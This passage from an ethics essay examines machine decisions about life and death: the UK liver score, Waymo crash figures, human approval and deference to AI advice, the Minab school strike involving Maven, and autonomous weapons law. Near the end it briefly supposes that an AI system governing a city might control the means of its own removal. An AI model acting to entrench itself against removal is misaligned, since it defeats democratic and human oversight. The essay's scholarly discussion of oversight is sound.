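The effect on younger patients is clearer. Researchers modelled the scores of 1,808 people assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally ill by the usual measures. The models predicted median survival without a transplant of 263 days for the older patients and 861 days for the younger ones. With a transplant, the predictions were almost equal, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. Many younger patients had to become severely ill before a liver offer was likely, while some older patients could reach the necessary score when they were still too well to qualify for a transplant.

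Part of the explanation is that the score looks only five years ahead. A 30-year-old woman might live another 40 years with a new liver, but the formula counts at most five of them. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the scheme is for. If the aim is to prevent deaths in the near future, it makes sense to give livers to the people who would die soonest, and death rates on the waiting list did become more equal across ages. But if the aim is to gain as many years of life as possible, the formula leaves out most of what a young patient could gain. The researchers also suspected that the waiting-list data were biased, in which case some of the predictions may be wrong.

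Before 2018, some doctors may have leaned towards younger patients and others towards older ones, so a patient who did badly at one centre might have done better at another. Under a single formula, an error that puts a patient at a disadvantage does so across the country. But the formula also made the problem easier to find, because researchers could enter different ages and see how the score changed. They could not have tested the private judgement of dozens of surgeons in this way.

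The service has revised the score, though slowly. It re-estimated the models in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set the weight of one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero. PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often appears in their twenties or thirties, complains in *NLOS* that other agreed adjustments had waited more than five years. The charity also calls livers from donors whose hearts have stopped a lifeline for some of its patients. The service still offers those livers to centres rather than to named people, and this has helped because doctors have had some room to make up for the score using judgement that did not share the formula's errors.

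A formal review in 2025 recommended that the score stop using age without adjustment and give more weight to need, and that patients be able to appeal. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups had also asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for the service to publish it in a form patients could understand. In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work to carry out its recommendations would follow. NHS Blood and Transplant said in an update that its statisticians were still examining what effect the recommendations would have.

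### Fewer victims, but different ones

Revising the score also changes who dies. When NHS Blood and Transplant simulated new estimates for the models, more patients with liver cancer came top of the list than under the old ones, which the service regarded as fairer to them. But the number of livers is the same, so a patient without cancer who would have had a transplant under the old estimates might not get one under the new.

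Driverless cars also change who gets hurt. In Waymo's figures, every type of injury crash below became less common, some much more than others.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

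Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected with human drivers and nearly half of Waymo's. The figures cover crashes regardless of fault, so in many of the rear-end collisions a human driver may have hit the Waymo from behind.

Waymo's cars had roughly 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Some of the 180 would probably have happened with a person driving too, but others may have hurt people who would otherwise have been unharmed. The totals don't show how many of these new crashes there were. The number could be anywhere from zero, which would mean the cars prevented about 840 crashes and caused no new ones, to 180, which would mean they prevented about 1,020 and caused 180 new ones.

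Someone hurt in one of the new crashes might object that the company injured her in order to help strangers. Foot's view that the duty not to injure is stronger than the duty to aid seems to support her. But this objection would also rule out nearly every safety measure. A seat belt occasionally traps someone in a burning car, and moving an ambulance station closer to most people moves it further from a few. We accept these measures because nobody chose the people they harm, and because, before the harm occurred, those people were safer with the measures than without them.

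The objection is much stronger when the new victims belong to a group identifiable in advance. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car was probably at less risk that morning than she would have been among human drivers. That isn't true of a 30-year-old with liver disease under a formula that works against people her age. She can complain that the scheme lowered her own chances for the sake of other people's, rather than just changing who would die, and fewer deaths overall would not answer that complaint.

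### Agreeing to the lower risk

People might settle the matter by agreeing to the machine in advance. Suppose each of the six people at the junction is equally likely to end up in any of the six places. In an emergency, each has about a 23 percent chance of dying if the person controls the lever and about a 17 percent chance if the machine does. Anyone who chiefly wants to survive should choose the machine. Even someone who agrees with Taurek that the numbers should not count can accept this reasoning, because nobody has to add one person's death to another's, and each of the six only has to decide whether having a human make the decision is worth an extra six percentage points of risk to herself.

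The effect of such an agreement depends on the kind of loss. If the man on the track has a claim to a human decision, he can presumably give it up, as a patient gives up a claim against the surgeon who cuts her open. He could not then complain that the machine wronged him by deciding. But if the loss is that nobody at the junction understands that a man is about to die, it remains even when he has given the railway permission to act without that understanding.

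However, hardly anyone has actually agreed. Showing that it would have been reasonable for everyone to accept a policy is evidence that the policy is fair, but it doesn't replace asking them. Actual agreement also means little without an alternative. A patient who joins the liver waiting list accepts the score in a sense, but her only other option is to go without the offer of a liver through the national system. Someone who picks a driverless taxi when an ordinary one is waiting beside it consents much more fully, though only for herself.

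Whether people would agree to a formula also depends on when they are asked. Before anyone knows who will fall ill, everybody may favour a liver scheme that prevents the most deaths. A woman of 28 who already has her diagnosis knows that a formula favouring older patients is bad for her. Arguably only the earlier choice is impartial, but even a healthy person who expects to grow old might want more protection at 28 than at 68, because she would lose so much more by dying at 28. Agreement in advance can therefore support using a formula without supporting one that favours older patients.

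Pedestrians have the least say of all. They never agreed to share the streets with driverless cars or with drunk drivers. If a city asked them which they would rather meet at a crossing, most would presumably choose whichever was less likely to hit them.

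## Human approval and decisions reserved for people

A railway that cannot choose between the woman and the controller could use both. The controller would calculate which way to send the trolley, but the rails would not move until she pressed a button to approve. Whether this combines the machine's accuracy with a human decision depends on what she knows and how much time she has.

### Vetoes, approvals and advice

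Some machines act unless a person objects. The Phalanx gun, for example, fires at incoming missiles by itself, but the ship's crew can stop it. Almost all autonomous weapons now in use have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Other machines must wait for a person's approval. Others only give advice, such as a risk score that a doctor looks at before choosing a treatment.

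The table compares these arrangements with full delegation, assuming that the person involved is competent and means well.

| What a person may supply | Machine decides | Human can veto | Human must approve | Human decides with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Only the designers', in advance | Only if she notices a problem in time | Yes, if she examines the case | Yes, though the advice may sway her |
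| The right reasons | Only those of whoever deployed it | At most, a reason not to interfere | Hers, if she would have refused without them | Hers |
| Respect | Nobody considers the individual | Usually nobody does | Somebody does, unless she signs unread | Somebody does |
| Responsibility | Makers and deployers | Shared, and she may get blame for what she could not stop | Hers as far as she could have refused | Mostly hers |
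| Regret | Perhaps nobody's | She may regret not stepping in | Hers, if she sees the act as her own | Hers |

Approving a recommendation is different from deciding with advice, though the two look very similar and the screen may be identical. A doctor who examines the patient first forms her own view, which the AI's score may then change. If she first sees the words "withdraw treatment" above a button, she needs a reason to disagree, and she may not look for one.

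An approval can catch a mistake. It can also mean that somebody has understood the decision and stands behind it, which Susienka thinks respect for a person requires. An approval may do either without the other. A consultant might spend an hour on every recommendation to withdraw treatment and never find a wrong one in her whole career. She would have saved nobody, but each patient would have had a doctor consider his life before it ended, which he may have been owed. A clerk who checks the names on the forms may prevent several deaths without thinking about any of the patients.

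If a person needs twenty minutes to consider each case properly, a thousand recommendations would take 333 hours, or more than 40 eight-hour shifts. An organisation that bought the machine for its speed will be tempted to shorten the reviews. The woman at the junction has only seconds, so her button could give her little more than a chance to notice that something looked badly wrong.

### Deference to the machine

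People who are supposed to check a machine's advice often just follow it. Susienka cites research in which AI recommendations strongly influenced practitioners even when they generally knew the systems' limitations. In one of these studies, by the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute, volunteers classified medical images with help from a biased program and kept making its mistakes after the help stopped. Susienka also points out that COMPAS, the program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was never meant to be used on its own, but often has been.

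Deferring to the machine can be reasonable. Suppose again that the woman at the junction chooses the right setting 90 percent of the time and the controller 99 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 emergencies they will disagree about 108 times. The controller will be right in 99 of those cases and the woman in 9. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, the trolley will go the right way only 90 percent of the time, the same as without the controller. If she can't tell which 9 cases she is right about, the best she can do is approve the controller's choice every time.

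A person who approves a machine's decisions can improve on them only if she has information the machine lacks, such as that there is snow on one of its cameras. A second opinion based on the same information is worth much less. This is a practical reason to give her separate sources and enough time to use them. But the more accurate the machine is, the less often her refusal would help.

Somebody who nearly always agrees with the machine may still get the blame when it is wrong. In *Responsibility and AI* (2019), a study for the Council of Europe, the legal scholar Karen Yeung warned that people placed in the loop could be held responsible for the failures of systems they had little real control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

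In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver, whose job was to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged only her, not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. American crash investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. She was partly responsible, since she could have watched the road, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

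### An experiment with a drone

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. Their 274 participants each oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather. Each time, participants saw six actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. One group could pick any of the six. For the others, a simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, it always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everybody experienced at least one.

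Participants then rated their responsibility on a seven-point scale. Those with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, and also felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash. People with two, four or six options did not differ significantly from one another. The paper is inconsistent about whether a lack of choice also changed how responsible people thought the AI was. It did not change how responsible they thought the AI's developer was.

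People with only one option also made the best decisions. Reducing six options to four or two didn't significantly improve accuracy, so the AI's help made the drone safer only when it left the overseer with only one action. Participants could still reject that action, but they did so in only about 3 percent of their decisions. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether the law should require human oversight where it doesn't improve decisions or give people real responsibility.

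They also warn about pseudo-choices. A designer who wanted overseers to feel responsible could leave a second option on the screen that would never help. The experiment suggests this might work, because having two options made people feel about as responsible as having six. But the overseer would then feel guilty about a crash she had no real chance of preventing, which is another form of Yeung's worry.

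The participants were not experts and nobody could get hurt, so a professional deciding about a patient might feel differently. The study also measured how responsible people felt, and they may have been mistaken. Someone who is given one option and can reject it is partly responsible for going ahead if rejecting it would have helped.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Another UN communication mentioned at least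 168 deaths, but not as a final count.

American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and suggested how to attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

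A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, though each approval could have taken longer, because many officers work at once and some targets had presumably been on a list for years. Targets listed years ago may be out of date. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Maven then recommended attacking the site on the first day. The officials said that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours. The military's specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

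The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share data with one another. Independent information like this makes a human check worth having, but it never reached the people who could have used it.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the deaths. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on sources who blamed people. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's later account, in which overreliance on the technology was one of several preventable failures. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).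 An article in Lawfare blames the Pentagon for scrapping practices meant to prevent such mistakes. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A program that passes on a wrong record may be working as its makers intended, and people may still rely on it too much. Bad records can also lead to deadly mistakes without AI. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States blamed out-of-date maps, an explanation China rejected. Nobody outside the review can tell yet whether staff with more time, or less faith in Maven, would have checked what was at the site in Minab.

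Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was embedded in Maven at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

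If Petraeus is right, somebody approved the strike, but the approval provided very little of what the table lists. The person probably believed that the missiles would hit a military site, so nobody considered the children's lives and decided that they should die. No one acted on a good reason for killing them, because there wasn't one. Whoever approved the strike may feel terrible regret. Responsibility is the item in the table most likely to remain, but it would also extend to those who kept the records, cut the specialists and set the pace.

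The strike is a hard case for anyone who thinks a human signature is enough, although it is not a matched pair, since the decision was disastrously wrong. Investigators may not even be able to find out what the signature was based on. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about an earlier deadly strike, a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether it had relied on AI.

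### A right to a human decision

If human approval can amount to so little, people may have a duty to make some decisions themselves. Susienka argues for a right to a human decision and names Aziz Huq and John Tasioulas as fellow advocates.

Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examines possible grounds for a right to have a person make the decision, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for governments to treat people as individuals, and effects on third parties. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 in every 100 people with a score of 30 percent go on to reoffend.

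Huq's alternative is a good remedy for bad machines, but the machine in a matched pair would already satisfy it. Anyone who still objects to that machine needs another reason, and Tasioulas offers one in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). He argues that how we reach a decision can matter as well as the result. A defendant may reasonably want a fellow human being who can take responsibility for the sentence to judge him, even if a program would have chosen the same sentence. This view is close to Susienka's, and both are more persuasive for a trial than for a collision.

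Susienka leaves it to public debate to decide which decisions the right should cover, but her grounds for it suggest slow decisions made by someone with a duty to the person concerned, such as sentencing or ending treatment. Those grounds probably don't cover braking. It is unclear whether they cover the British liver score, because a surgeon has a duty to her own patient, but choosing between that patient and another doctor's is not up to either doctor.

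European law already contains a limited version of the right. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people may generally refuse to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The word "solely" could make the rule easy to avoid, since a company might have an employee sign every decision the program makes. European data regulators have said that a token gesture doesn't count and the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. The drone experiment suggests that this is hard to check, because an overseer whose second option was worthless may sincerely report that she had a choice.

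The regulation lets people give up this protection by explicit consent, though they can still ask for a human to step in. Whether people should be able to waive a right to a human decision depends on why they have it. If it exists for the defendant's sake, he should be able to decline it, as a patient can decline treatment. Susienka would allow that, but the defendant can't consent on behalf of the judges and citizens who, in her view, also lose something. Similarly, a defendant in an American federal court can give up a jury trial only if the prosecution and the judge agree, partly because the public also has an interest in juries.

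People might also waive the right because they couldn't wait for a human hearing. Suppose a man in jail can have a program's decision on his release tomorrow or a judge's in eight months. He will probably choose the program, and this shows little about what he thinks of human judges. The right would then mostly protect people who could wait. To offer the choice fairly, a court would have to make the human hearing available about as soon as the program's decision.

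### The Red Cross and weapons that target people

*Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), posted on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December, called for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC had proposed wording for such a ban in August. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would bar states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or weapons whose target profile represents people.

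The organisation's representative told Al-Monitor (2026) that bans were essential for autonomous weapons that target people and for those whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict. The organisation would allow others, but only against targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A warship is very unlikely to be in civilian use by the time a weapon reaches it, whereas a bus that has carried soldiers may be carrying civilians again.

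Most of the reasons in the ICRC working paper concern mistakes and misuse. The paper says it is hard to envisage realistic combat in which these weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also raises concerns that police forces would use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and that the weapons would spread to armed groups and criminals. A machine that recognised surrender perfectly would address the first of these concerns but not the others.

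The ICRC also has an ethical reason. In the summary of its legal position, it says that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines "diminishes both the moral agency of the users" and the dignity of the people attacked. Because this claim is about moral loss, it would apply even to an accurate weapon.

The proposed ban addresses the worries about mistakes better than it addresses the moral loss. A weapon could still destroy a tank with four soldiers inside, because its target profile would describe the tank. No commander would have decided that those particular soldiers should die, and the same would be true if the weapon had attacked them on foot. Someone who thinks they had a claim to a human decision should object to both attacks. But the ban avoids one of the odd results of the argument about acting for the right reasons, which seemed to count against a mine that could spare children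 but not against an ordinary one. The proposed wording covers any mine set off by a person's presence, whether or not the mine makes anything like a choice.

The ban would not have covered Minab either, because Maven helps people decide and the ICRC position paper excludes such software. The paper does say that the people who plan and carry out attacks must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine. It also says that anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must first make sure that every strike it could make while active would be lawful. A commander could perhaps do this for a gun that guards an empty stretch of sea for an hour, but hardly for a drone that searches a town for a week.

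### The outcome in Geneva

The states that could adopt such a ban met in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the convention's 128 member states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. According to Jurist, a legal news service, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

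The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide later whether it will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker overnight. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the phrase about prohibitions, and they were gone by 3:30. Løvold writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty, but the final wording supports the general account.

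Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted binding rules. They argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Russia says those laws already cover it and any discussion must also respect states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

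Russia's legal point is partly right, since general rules against attacking civilians apply to any weapon. But that leaves open what those rules require of a commander who cannot know whom her weapon will attack, and the Red Cross says it wants some protections that go beyond existing law. The disagreement is mostly about risk, control and military advantage. A government could believe that every killing by a machine involves a moral loss and still oppose a treaty because it expected its enemies to cheat.

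### Amodei's distinction between governing and driving

The leaders of AI companies publicly debated a much broader kind of delegation that month. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping people in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

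Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction makes sense when the concern is power. A city that dislikes driverless cars can ban them, and voters can replace the officials who let them in, but a system that governed the city might control the means of its own removal. The distinction doesn't, however, separate decisions about life and death from other decisions, since a car that is only completing a task may still have to hit one person or another.

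Some tasks also involve a policy choice. The health service uses the liver score to rank patients, and that ranking depends on a view about whose life should come first. Elected officials could choose that view openly and change it when they liked, which would answer Amodei's concern about democracy. But a patient ranked second might still want to know whether anyone had looked at her case.
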